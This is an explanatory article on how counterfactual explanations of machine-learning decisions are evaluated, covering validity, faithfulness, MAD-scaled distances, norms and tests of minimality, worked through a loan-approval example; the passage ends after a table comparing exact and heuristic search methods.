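# Evaluating counterfactual explanations: faithfulness, cost of achievement and distance-based measures

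## Counterfactual explanations and what their scores measure

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to differ in an input for a machine-learning model to reach another decision. Lenders, employers and doctors use models that turn a list of facts about a person (the features) into a decision, and many of these models have too many internal parameters for anyone to follow. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain single decisions without describing the model's inner workings. In their example, a lender refused a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 but would have offered it if the income had been £45,000.

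A counterfactual, x', is an altered copy of the input x that the model originally decided on. It would receive the desired decision, and every feature that the explanation does not mention keeps its old value. Wachter and colleagues wanted the alteration to be as small as possible, and borrowed from philosophy the idea of the "closest possible world" in which the outcome is different. They also accepted from the start that one decision can have several counterfactuals, and that a varied set may help a person more than the single closest one. Researchers have since built many generators (methods that search for counterfactuals), and different generators return different answers for the same refusal, so evaluation is needed to judge which answers are good.

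### A loan with two ways to approval

A small example, which follows one in Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, shows the difficulty. A model approves a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000

with both amounts in dollars. The applicant earns 75,000 a year and has 25,000 in savings, which gives a score of 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000. The model refuses the loan, and the applicant is 25,000 points short. Counterfactual A closes the gap through salary alone and counterfactual B through savings alone.

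| | Salary | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 | Refused |
| Counterfactual A | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 | Approved |
| Counterfactual B | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 | Approved |

Karimi and colleagues write the rule with a sign function, which is zero at exactly 225,000, meaning neither approval nor denial. If that score counts as an approval, both A and B are approved.

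There are many other counterfactuals. A salary of 87,500 with savings of 27,500 also comes to 225,000, and a salary of 300,000 puts the total well above the threshold. A and B are the two that change only one feature, and only by enough to change the model's decision.

### How a generator finds a counterfactual

Most generators treat the task as a minimisation problem. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023), in *Explaining Black-Box Models Through Counterfactuals*, give the usual form:

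minimise over x':  ℓ(M(x'), t) + λ · h(x')

M(x') is the output of the model M for the candidate counterfactual x', and the target t is the desired decision. The prediction loss ℓ measures how far the output is from the target. The penalty h measures how costly or complex the change from x to x' is. In the simplest generators, h is the distance between x and x'. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the loss.

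If the model is differentiable, as neural networks are, the generator can solve this by gradient descent, repeatedly shifting the candidate a little in a direction that lowers the total. Engineers train models in much the same way, but counterfactual search changes the data instead of the model's parameters. Wachter and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points because it can settle in different local minima, and they suggested offering the different results as a diverse set of counterfactuals.

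The loan example shows the effect of λ. Suppose ℓ is the number of points by which the score falls short of 225,000 and h is the number of dollars changed. An extra dollar of savings lowers ℓ by 5 and raises the penalty by λ. With λ = 2, the search moves to B, where the total is 0 + 2 × 5,000 = 10,000, compared with 25,000 for the original input and 50,000 for A. With λ = 6, the total for B rises to 30,000 while the original input stays at 25,000, so the minimum is the original input, which the model has already rejected. A search of this kind can therefore fail to return a counterfactual. The stricter version of the problem, which minimises h(x') subject to M(x') = t, rules this out by definition but is harder to solve with gradients.

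The weight λ can multiply different terms in different papers, which matters when comparing their settings. In the original formula of Wachter and colleagues, it multiplies the prediction loss, and the generator raises it step by step until the output is close enough to the target. A large λ therefore pushes the search towards the desired decision. In the later form, λ multiplies the distance, so a large value keeps the search close to the original input.

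### Validity and fidelity

Because searches can fail, the first thing to check is validity: whether the model really gives the desired decision on x'. For one counterfactual the answer is yes or no. For a generator that researchers have run on N people, *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) gives the share of successes:

validity = (1/N) · Σ 1[M(xᵢ') = t]

where the bracket counts 1 if the model gives person i the target decision on the counterfactual and 0 if it does not. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, likewise reports a success rate. For models that predict a quantity and not a category, it replaces the rate with the mean absolute error between the prediction and the target, so that lower is better.

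Some papers use a weaker definition of validity. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski, 2024) counts x' as valid if its prediction merely differs from the one for x. The two definitions are equivalent for a loan, which has only two possible outcomes, but not for a classifier of handwritten digits, where a search for a change that turns a 9 into a 7 might end at a 4. Checking validity matters in practice. Stępka and colleagues pooled the output of several generators and had to discard some candidates because the model's decision had not changed to the desired one.

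Fidelity is the agreement between an explanation and the model's predictions. The measure comes from a different branch of explainable AI, where tools such as LIME and SHAP explain a complicated model by fitting a simple stand-in to its behaviour around one input. The stand-in may be wrong, so researchers measure how often its predictions match the model's. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that a stand-in that agrees 99 per cent of the time is still useless, and possibly misleading, for one prediction in every hundred. Counterfactual search gets the decision from the model itself rather than a stand-in, so every valid counterfactual has full fidelity by construction.

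That is an advantage over LIME and SHAP, but it also means that fidelity can't distinguish between counterfactuals. A and B both have full fidelity, and so does the salary of 300,000. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) showed this with images in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, with an accuracy above 90 per cent on test images, and used three generators to turn the same 9 into a 7. The generator of Wachter and colleagues, which only penalises distance, returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A second generator, which tries to maximise the model's confidence, produced something that looked like an adversarial example, an image altered to fool a classifier. The third, REVISE, searches with the help of a separate model that has learned what digits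 look like, and it produced the most convincing 7. The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

Validity and fidelity do not show which of them best reflects how the classifier works. The REVISE image looks convincing, but that may come from the separate model rather than the classifier under study. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) finds that the field still has no clear guidelines for scoring counterfactuals beyond the check for validity, and no single best method. Most papers that introduce a new generator show that it does better on selected measures, often ones built into its search.

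### Near, hard to achieve, or faithful

Besides validity, researchers mostly measure three things about a counterfactual: how close it is to the original input, how hard it would be for the person to achieve, and how faithfully it shows what the model does.

Nearness covers proximity, the distance between x and x', and sparsity, the number of features that change. A and B tie on sparsity. B is closer in plain dollars (5,000 against 25,000) and, by a smaller margin, in percentage change in the feature (20 against 33). Other distance measures can shrink the gap further or reverse it, and the choice significantly affects results, according to the online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Stępka and colleagues observe that counterfactuals right at the decision boundary, such as A and B, score better on proximity, while those deep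 among cases of the desired class score better on other measures but usually lie further from the original input.

Difficulty depends on facts about the person's life that the model has no data on. Someone with heavy rent who is about to get a promotion may be unable to save an extra five thousand dollars, so A is easier for them even though it requires a change five times as large in dollars. Distance can be measured without knowing these facts, but an early test suggests that it is a rough substitute for effort. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), the counterfactual that 20 online workers preferred matched the one that proximity would pick in only 63.81 per cent of cases. The sample is small, and preference is not quite the same as effort.

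Faithfulness is the least settled of the three, because authors have used the word for at least four different properties:

- Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked language models to edit a text so that their own classification of it would change, and they use "faithfulness" for the share of edits that do flip the decision.
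- Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, treat a nearest counterfactual as a claim that every closer point keeps the original decision, so it is faithful only so far as it is truly minimal.
- Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, call a counterfactual faithful if it lies near real data, which means that it is not an outlier and is close to cases that the model classified correctly.
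- Altmeyer and colleagues, in the paper with the digits, mean that the counterfactual matches what the model has learned about the data, whether or not the model has learned it well.

A and B fare differently under these definitions. Both flip the decision, so both are faithful in the sense of Kalyvas and colleagues, whose measure most other authors call validity. Passing this test is less trivial for language models, which write the new text themselves without a search to guarantee that it flips the decision. If minimal means the smallest change in dollars, A fails because B requires a smaller change and the model approves it. Whether either lies near real data depends on the lender's records, for instance on whether approved applicants who earn 75,000 tend to have about 30,000 saved. Comparing A and B with what the model has learned would require a way to generate typical approved applicants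 from the model itself.

Calling a generator's counterfactuals "faithful" therefore means little without specifying which property is meant. Counterfactuals with these properties can also score worse on difficulty or distance. Pawelczyk and colleagues, who score difficulty separately, found that counterfactuals near real data tended to be harder to achieve.

### Understanding a model and advising a person

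The question that matters most depends on the counterfactual's purpose. Wachter and colleagues hoped counterfactuals would help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change to get a better result later. The first two uses concern a decision the model has already made, while the third is advice for the future. Researchers call a counterfactual that serves as advice "recourse".

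An experiment from the same paper shows that a counterfactual can be useless as advice but valuable as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, using data known to produce models biased against Black students. For one Black student with an exam score of 28, the search found that the model would have predicted an average grade if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. The student cannot act on this, but it reveals something very important about the model, which is that its prediction depends on race. A generator designed for recourse would normally forbid any change to race, and so would have hidden this dependence. Wachter and colleagues add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part in the prediction.

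A counterfactual holds all other features constant, which can mislead someone who tries to act on it. Counterfactual A is true of the loan formula even if nobody could carry it out. But people who get a raise usually save some of it, so an applicant who aims for a salary of 100,000 may be aiming higher than necessary. Karimi and colleagues object that people learn from counterfactual explanations where they need to get to, but not how to get there. Wachter and colleagues had left out causal links between features on purpose. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build, and that one use of a counterfactual is to help people check their records for mistakes. Counterfactual B, for example, might prompt the applicant to ask whether the bank had recorded their savings correctly, and a typing error in that field has nothing to do with salary.

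One organisation may well need both kinds of counterfactual from the same model. Stępka and colleagues describe a company that trains a neural network to shortlist job applications. The company's auditors can check whether the model discriminates by looking for counterfactuals that change only a sensitive feature, even if nobody could make that change in practice. A rejected candidate wants to know which qualifications were missing, so a counterfactual that requires another ten years of experience is of little use to them, even if it describes the model accurately.

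## Distance from the original input

The usual measure of proximity is a formula that Wachter and colleagues proposed in the same paper as counterfactual explanations themselves. It adds up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by a number that reflects how much the feature usually varies:

d(x, x') = Σₖ |xₖ − x'ₖ| / MADₖ

Here xₖ is the value of feature k in the original input, x'ₖ is its value in the counterfactual, and MADₖ is the feature's median absolute deviation over a set of real cases, normally the training data. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that the literature had mostly settled on this formula. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) still describes MAD scaling as a common choice for numerical features.

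A feature's MAD is the median of the cases' distances from the feature's median. If the lender in the loan example has records of five past applicants, with salaries of 40,000, 55,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 300,000, the median salary is 60,000. The distances from it are 20,000, 5,000, 0, 20,000 and 240,000, and their median, 20,000, is the MAD. If the same applicants had savings of 18,000, 22,000, 25,000, 27,000 and 90,000, the MAD for savings would be 3,000.

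Wachter and colleagues gave several reasons for their choice. Dividing by the MAD lets a feature that varies a lot between people change a lot in a counterfactual without making it distant. The MAD is also less sensitive to outliers than the standard deviation. If the highest of the five salaries were 3 million instead of 300,000, the MAD would still be 20,000, but the standard deviation would rise from about 97,000 to about 1.2 million. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features and are therefore easier to explain. They called the formula a "sensible first choice" and expected others to refine it for particular subjects and tasks.

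### How scaling changes the ranking

Counterfactual B (more savings) is nearer than A (more salary) in dollars, but A is nearer when the distances are scaled by the MADs above. Two other common scales are the standard deviation and the range, which is the highest value minus the lowest. For the same five records, B is nearer on both.

| Scale | Salary unit | Savings unit | Distance of A | Distance of B | Nearer |
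|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 25,000 | 5,000 | B |
| MAD | 20,000 | 3,000 | 1.25 | 1.67 | A |
| Standard deviation | 97,300 | 27,000 | 0.26 | 0.19 | B |
| Range | 260,000 | 72,000 | 0.10 | 0.07 | B |

A requires five times as many dollars as B, so A is nearer whenever the salary unit is more than five times the savings unit. The ratio is 6.7 for the MADs, which makes A nearer, and about 3.6 for the standard deviations and ranges, which makes B nearer. The standard deviations and ranges depend heavily on the highest salary and the highest savings. A small change in the records could also change the result. If the savings MAD were 4,000, A and B would both be at a distance of 1.25.

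The model and the applicant are the same in every row of this table. Practical limits sometimes determine the scale. *CERTIFAI* (2019), which describes a generator based on a genetic algorithm, notes that MAD scaling is impossible without access to training data. *GeCo* (2021), which presents a generator built for speed, normally scales by range but suggests the MAD or the standard deviation for features whose range is unknown or unbounded.

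### How the norm changes the nearest counterfactual

After scaling, a distance formula has to combine the changes in separate features into one number. Researchers mostly use one of four formulas, known as norms. If δₖ is the scaled change in feature k, they are:

- L0: the number of features for which δₖ is not zero (this is sparsity)
- L1: Σₖ |δₖ|
- L2, or Euclidean distance: √(Σₖ δₖ²)
- Maximum norm: the largest |δₖ|

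Wachter and colleagues therefore use the L1 norm with MAD scaling as their distance. L0 is not strictly a norm, but researchers in this field call it one.

The loan example shows why L1 tends to concentrate the change in few features and L2 tends to spread it. The applicant is 25,000 points short. A rise of one MAD in salary adds 20,000 points, and a rise of one MAD in savings adds 3,000 × 5 = 15,000 points. If u and v are the changes in salary and savings, in MADs, any counterfactual on the decision boundary satisfies

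20,000u + 15,000v = 25,000

Under L1, changing either feature by one MAD adds the same amount to the distance. Salary adds more points per MAD than savings, so shifting any part of the change from salary to savings increases the total distance. The distance is smallest when only salary changes, with u = 25,000 / 20,000 = 1.25, which is counterfactual A.

Under L2, the changes are squared, so each further step in the same feature adds more to the sum than the one before. At some point, raising savings a little increases the distance less than raising salary further. The distance is smallest when u and v are in the same ratio as the points they earn, 4 to 3, so u = 0.8 and v = 0.6. In dollars, salary rises by 16,000 and savings by 1,800, and the distance is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.0. Under the maximum norm, the two changes are equal, with u = v = 0.71.

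| Counterfactual | Salary | Savings | L0 | L1 | L2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +25,000 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| B | 0 | +5,000 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| L2 minimum | +16,000 | +1,800 | 2 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Maximum-norm minimum | +14,286 | +2,143 | 2 | 1.43 | 1.01 | 0.71 |

L0 can't distinguish A from B, or either from a salary of 300,000, because each changes only one feature. Researchers therefore usually combine it with another norm. In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) use a weighted sum of L0, L1 and the maximum norm, with range scaling. The weights let them limit the number of features changed, the average change and the largest single change.

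Some papers leave out the square root in L2. *ElliCE* (2026), which presents a method for recourse that stays valid across many similar models, defines its Euclidean distance this way. Omitting the root doesn't change which counterfactual is nearest, but a distance of 3 becomes 9, so a generator that adds the distance to a prediction loss will need a different weight λ.

Wachter and colleagues tested three distances on the neural network that predicts law students' grades. For the Black student with an exam score of 28, the search returned a different route to an average predicted grade each time:

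| Distance | Earlier grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared L2, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared L2, scaled by standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| L1, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

Without scaling, one grade point costs as much as one exam point, even though grades vary over a much smaller range. The search therefore made large changes to grades and small ones to exam scores. It proposed a grade average of 8.4 for another student and −1.6 for a third, neither of which is possible. Scaling brought the grades back to normal values, and the L1 norm then left them unchanged. (The printed formula for the scaled L2 distance divides each squared change by the standard deviation. Dividing by its square, the variance, would be more usual, and would cancel the units completely.)

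### Features that are categories

In the same experiment, the data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search allowed any number and proposed values such as 0.9 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search twice, once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, and keeping the closer result.

That ensures a meaningful value, but the distance formula still needs to know how much a change of category counts. Gower's distance, which dates from 1971, is a common answer. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) gives it in this form, for p features:

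d(x, x') = (1/p) · ( Σ over numerical features |xₖ − x'ₖ| / rangeₖ + Σ over categorical features 1[xₖ ≠ x'ₖ] )

A numerical feature contributes its change divided by its range, and a categorical feature contributes 1 if it changes and 0 if it does not. The result lies between 0 and 1 as long as the values stay within the range. For ordered categories, such as levels of education, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) treats the categories' ranks as numbers.

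Asael and colleagues describe another common approach, which adds the number of changed categories to the MAD-scaled L1 distance. This approach and Gower's distance can rank the same options in opposite orders. Suppose the lender also approves anyone who has a guarantor, and the applicant has none. Under Gower's distance, with three features and the ranges above, A is at 0.03, B at 0.02 and finding a guarantor at 0.33. With MAD scaling and a count, A is at 1.25, B at 1.67 and the guarantor at 1. The guarantor goes from farthest to nearest because a change of category counts as much as a move across the whole range of a numerical feature under Gower's distance, but only as much as a move of one MAD in the other formula. *ElliCE* includes optional weights for categories, to reflect how hard each one is to change, but someone has to choose those weights.

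### What a distance assumes

Scaling assumes that the training data can show how much of one feature is equivalent to a given amount of another. Barocas and colleagues object that this is somewhat arbitrary from the point of view of the person affected. In their example, one lender's data make 5,000 of annual income equivalent to a year in the job, while a competitor's data make it 10,000. Suppose both lenders would approve the same applicant with either 7,000 more in income or one more year in the job. The first lender would count the extra income as 1.4 years and recommend waiting, while the competitor would count it as 0.7 years and recommend earning more. Barocas and colleagues argue that a sensible scale would need an outside reference, such as the money, effort or time that a change requires, and that this varies from person to person.

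Sometimes the MAD provides no usable scale. Suppose 80 out of 100 past applicants had no missed payments and 20 had one. The median is 0 and most applicants are at the median, so the MAD is also 0 and the formula divides by zero. If the software treats the result as infinite, the generator will never propose a clean payment record, even if the missed payment was the reason for the refusal. An engineer could instead use the range, which is 1, or the standard deviation, which is 0.4. Removing one missed payment would then be at distance 1 using the range, which is nearer than A, or 2.5 using the standard deviation, which is further away than B.

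Every feature coded as 0 or 1, such as race in the law school data, has the same problem unless the cases split exactly in half. Wachter and colleagues do not mention a substitute when they define the distance, but their search did change race, so they presumably used one. Counting categories separately avoids the problem for yes-or-no features, but not for counts such as the number of missed payments.

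A sum of changes also treats the features as unrelated. In an example from Asael and colleagues, a classifier predicts that a Manhattan flat with one bedroom, one bathroom and 679 square feet is worth less than $1 million. One counterfactual from DiCE, a popular generator, enlarges the flat to 1,750 square feet but keeps one bedroom and one bathroom. A real flat of that size would probably have more rooms, but under L1 each added room only increases the distance.

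Asael and colleagues checked counterfactuals against logical rules about which values occur together, for example that a home with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type is not smaller. Across four datasets, between 55.9 and 100 per cent of DiCE's counterfactuals broke at least one rule. The researchers' own method removed all the violations, and on most datasets it increased the distance by less than 10 per cent. This suggests that realistic counterfactuals often exist only slightly further away than those selected by distance alone. The Mahalanobis distance, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists among the alternatives in its review of evaluation metrics, instead counts a joint change as smaller if the features usually move together in that way, but it requires an estimate of their correlations.

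Distances based on absolute values count an increase in a feature as much as an equal decrease. Barocas and colleagues point out that a credit model might learn to favour people who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have stayed for five or more. An applicant with one year in the job and an applicant with five are then both one year from approval, but only the first can get there by waiting. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) therefore uses distances with separate weights for each feature and direction. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) keeps a symmetric distance but adds constraints, for instance that a person's level of education cannot fall.

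The last assumption is that a scaled change of a given size means the same whatever the starting value. One MAD of savings is 3,000, whether an applicant has 25,000 or 60,000. In the lender's five records, an applicant with 25,000 would overtake somebody by saving another 3,000, but an applicant with 60,000 would overtake nobody. The formula measures only how far x' is from x and doesn't account for where other people are.

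Minimising distance from the original input can lead a search to regions of the input space that contain no real people. In *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) found that, for a linear regression model with normally distributed data, minimising squared prediction error plus squared Euclidean distance could put the counterfactuals entirely in regions where the data had almost zero probability. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, warn that the nearest counterfactuals often resemble adversarial examples more than meaningful explanations. Both groups propose remedies that use more information than the distance between two points.

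### Why researchers still use distance

These are serious weaknesses, but a distance has practical advantages that are hard to match. It is cheap to compute, because it needs only a subtraction and a division for each feature. It can also make the search itself easier. For credit scorecards, which add up points for each feature, the scorecard paper expresses the L1 distance in linear terms that standard optimisation software can handle. The result is reproducible too. Two auditors with the same counterfactual, the same scales and the same norm will get the same number, without having to survey anyone or train a second model. (Whether a generator has really found the nearest counterfactual is a separate matter.)

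Wachter and colleagues also had a specific defence of adding up the changes as if the features were independent. It applies when people use counterfactuals to check their records, because mistakes in different fields often are independent. They suggest modelling such errors with a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size. For independent errors eₖ with typical sizes sₖ, the combined probability is proportional to

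exp(−Σₖ |eₖ| / sₖ)

The most probable set of errors is therefore the one with the smallest scaled L1 distance. If the lender had recorded the applicant's data wrongly and should have approved the loan, the L1 minimum would be the most likely correction. This justifies L1 well, but it is a weaker justification for scaling by the MAD, which measures how much people differ from one another. When most applicants have similar savings, the MAD for savings is small, but a clerk who leaves out a digit still makes just as large a mistake.

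Distance is most useful for finding the decision boundary. If features can vary continuously, the nearest counterfactual must be on the boundary, because any counterfactual beyond it could be moved closer to the original input x and still receive the desired decision. The distance then measures how close the person came to receiving that decision.

For a linear model like the lender's, most of the disagreements above don't affect this use. The smallest L2 distance is the shortfall in points divided by √(20,000² + 15,000²) = 25,000, so a shortfall of 25,000 points gives a distance of 1.0. Using another scale, L1 or the maximum norm changes only the constant. Someone who is 2,000 points short is therefore closer to approval than someone who is 25,000 points short under any of these distances, even though the choice of distance affects whether the recommendation is a higher salary, more savings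 or both. Neural networks usually have curved boundaries, so for them even the order of two applicants can depend on the distance chosen.

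## Testing whether a counterfactual is really minimal

The distance to a counterfactual shows how close a person came to the desired decision only if there is no nearer counterfactual. Many generators can't guarantee this because they search only some of the possible inputs and return the nearest counterfactual they find.

Dasgupta and colleagues interpret a nearest counterfactual as a claim that every closer point keeps the original decision, and they describe a way to test it. Under the L2 norm, the points closer to the input x than the counterfactual x' is form a disc centred on x when there are two features, and a ball when there are more. A single point inside this region with the desired decision proves that x' is not the nearest counterfactual.

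Counterfactual A, which raises the applicant's salary by 25,000, fails this test. Its L2 distance from the applicant, measured in MADs, is 1.25, but the model approves points as close as 1.0. For example, it approves a salary of 93,000 with savings of 27,000, at a distance of 1.12.

Under L1, A is the nearest counterfactual and would pass. The test therefore has to use the same distance and restrictions as the generator. If a generator isn't allowed to change race, a closer point with a different race doesn't show that the search went wrong.

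### Consistency and sufficiency

The test belongs to a general framework for checking how faithful explanations are to a model. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a photograph "savannah", with the explanation that it contains a zebra. Consistency means that all photographs with this explanation get the same label. Sufficiency means that all photographs containing a zebra get the same label, even if the explanation for some of them is a baobab tree. Both are probabilities:

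consistency(x) = Pr( M(z) = M(x), given that e(z) = e(x) )

sufficiency(x) = Pr( M(z) = M(x), given that e(x) applies to z )

Here e(x) is the explanation for x, and z is a random input from the population on which people use the model.

Consistency is not very informative about counterfactuals when there are only two outcomes, because two applicants with the same valid counterfactual must both have the opposite decision to it, and therefore the same decision as each other. Minimality can be tested with sufficiency instead. A nearest counterfactual applies to every point in the ball around the applicant, meaning all points closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is. Its sufficiency is the share of that ball in which the model keeps its original decision, which is 100 per cent if the counterfactual is minimal.

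In the loan example, the decision boundary cuts a thin slice off A's disc. If the points are spread evenly, the slice's share of the disc follows from the angle θ = arccos(1.0 / 1.25) = 0.6435:

(θ − sin θ · cos θ) / π = (0.6435 − 0.48) / 3.1416 = 0.052

The chance that n random points all miss the slice is (1 − 0.052)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 57. Counterfactual B, which adds 5,000 to savings, overshoots by more and is easier to detect.

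| Counterfactual | Distance (L2) | Approved share of disc | Sufficiency | Draws for a 95% chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 minimum | 1.00 | 0% | 100% | None exists |
| A | 1.25 | 5.2% | 94.8% | 57 |
| B | 1.67 | 14.2% | 85.8% | 20 |

If 57 draws find no violation, the counterfactual may still not be minimal, because the approved slice could be smaller than A's.

### How many samples an estimate needs

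The number of samples needed for one explanation depends only on the precision required. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 600 random samples from the ball estimate the explanation's sufficiency to within 5 percentage points with 90 per cent probability. The number grows with the inverse square of the error, so an estimate to within 1 percentage point takes about 15,000 samples.

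Dasgupta and colleagues also estimate an average score for a whole explanation system. For each input in a sample, they find the other sampled inputs to which its explanation applies, and calculate what share of them have the same decision. An input whose explanation applies to no others counts as zero. They prove that the mean squared error is at most ε if the sample size n satisfies

n ≥ R · (12/ε) · log(3/ε)

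where R is the number of different explanations that the system can give. This bound is very cautious. In one experiment, a decision tree with 2,048 leaves explained its own predictions, with one explanation per leaf, so the true score was 1. The estimate reached 0.9 after 4,300 samples, whereas the bound for an error of that size (ε = 0.01) comes to about 14 million.

This estimator works poorly for counterfactuals because they rarely repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues ran the generator DiCE on Adult, a census dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000. Every counterfactual was unique, so the estimated consistency was 0, even though valid counterfactuals for a two-outcome model have a true consistency of 1. Keeping only the direction of each change reduced the share of unique explanations to 4 per cent and raised the estimate to 0.91. But that score applies to much vaguer explanations,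 such as "more savings" instead of "savings of 30,000". Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that no estimator can solve the problem in general, because if explanations never repeat in a finite sample, the data can't be used to distinguish a system with perfect consistency from one with a consistency of 0.5.

The ball test avoids this difficulty. An auditor who can query the model can create as many points inside the ball as they like.

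### Many features and uneven populations

Uniform sampling quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Suppose the lender records extra features that the model ignores. Approved points still begin at 1.0 and A is still at 1.25, but the approved share of the ball shrinks:

| Features | Approved share of ball | Draws for a 95% chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2% | 57 |
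| 5 | 0.86% | about 350 |
| 10 | 0.051% | about 5,800 |
| 20 | 0.00023% | about 1.3 million |

A point is approved only if it lies at least 1.0 from x in one particular direction. A random point's distance from x is spread across all the features, so the point rarely lies that far away in any single direction. With 20 features, 600 draws would almost certainly put A's sufficiency at 100 per cent. This is an excellent estimate of sufficiency, but A is still 25 per cent further from x than necessary.

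Estimated sufficiency also depends on the sampling distribution. Dasgupta and colleagues define sufficiency over the inputs that arise in practice, which are not spread evenly. Suppose the lender's five past applicants rank in the same order by salary and by savings. Two of them fall inside A's disc, one with a salary of 60,000 and savings of 25,000, and the other with 80,000 and 27,000. The model refuses both, so the estimated sufficiency is 100 per cent. A larger sample could give the same result if few real applicants fall in the approved slice.

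Sampling real applicants estimates how often the claim would be wrong for people who apply, while uniform sampling estimates the share of the surrounding space where it is wrong. The error rate among applicants can change when the population changes. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into two groups with different proportions of high earners. The consistency of all four explanation methods they tried, including counterfactuals, differed between the groups.

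A directed search is usually better than either for checking minimality. With the lender's linear formula, following the gradient from x leads to the nearest approved point. But with a more complicated model, a directed search can also miss a violation.

### Sets of changes that cannot be reduced

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, use a different test, which concerns the set of features that change. They first choose a replacement value for each feature, such as the population average. A set of features E explains the decision if replacing all of them changes the decision (they call such a set "causal") and replacing any smaller subset of E does not (they call it "irreducible"). If x_E is the input after the replacements:

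M(x_E) ≠ M(x), and M(x_F) = M(x) for every proper subset F of E

This removes superfluous changes, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest set. Suppose again that the lender approves anyone with a guarantor, and that the replacement values are a salary of 91,000, savings of 26,800 and a guarantor. Adding the guarantor is enough for approval. Changing salary and savings together is also enough, with a score of 225,000, but neither change is enough alone (salary gives 216,000 and savings 209,000). Both sets are irreducible, but the second has twice as many features. In a credit example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, a refusal has two explanations with one feature each (the loan amount and the applicant's income) and a third that needs two credit score fields.

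Irreducibility also doesn't limit the size of a change. A counterfactual that sets the salary to 300,000 is irreducible, because it changes only one feature and the model predicts a refusal without that change.

Irreducibility is much easier to check than minimum size. A set of ten features has 1,022 smaller non-empty subsets, which a computer can test quickly. If the model's structure is unknown and there are 100 features to choose from, it could take about two trillion checks to prove that no set of nine or fewer works.

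Researchers often use best-first search, which keeps extending the most promising set by one feature. According to *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019), one such algorithm, SEDC, finds the smallest set for linear models. For nonlinear models it stops at a preset limit, so the set it returns may not even be irreducible. Fernández-Loría and colleagues finish by checking the subsets. But they don't assume the shortest explanation is the best, because it may depend on a feature the person can't change.

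### Exact and heuristic search

An exact search has to find a valid counterfactual and prove that none is closer. Karimi and colleagues do this with a solver, a program that determines whether any solution to a set of logical conditions exists. They use it to check whether there is a counterfactual within a given distance, and each check halves the interval that could contain the minimum distance. In the loan example, the search could start between 0 and A's distance of 1.25. The solver would find nothing within 0.625, nothing within 0.9375, and then a counterfactual within 1.09, so the minimum must be between 0.9375 and 1.09. When the solver finds nothing, it rules out every point within the distance, whereas random sampling rules out only the points it sampled.

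For random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, the search can use the model's geometry. The trees divide the input space into boxes, and the prediction is constant within each box. The nearest counterfactual is the closest point of the closest box with the desired decision. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, arrange these boxes in nested groups. If an entire group is further away than the best box found so far, the search can skip it without losing the guarantee. They used the exact minimum to measure how far three heuristic methods overshot, on five datasets with forests of 100 trees:

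| Method | How it searches | Average distance relative to the minimum | Searches with no valid counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIRE | Only regions that contain training data | 1.1 to 3.4 times | 0% |
| Feature tweaking | Alternative paths through single trees | 1.0 to 3.2 times | 41 to 93% |
| DiCE | Random sampling | 1.0 to 4.8 times | 1 to 17% |

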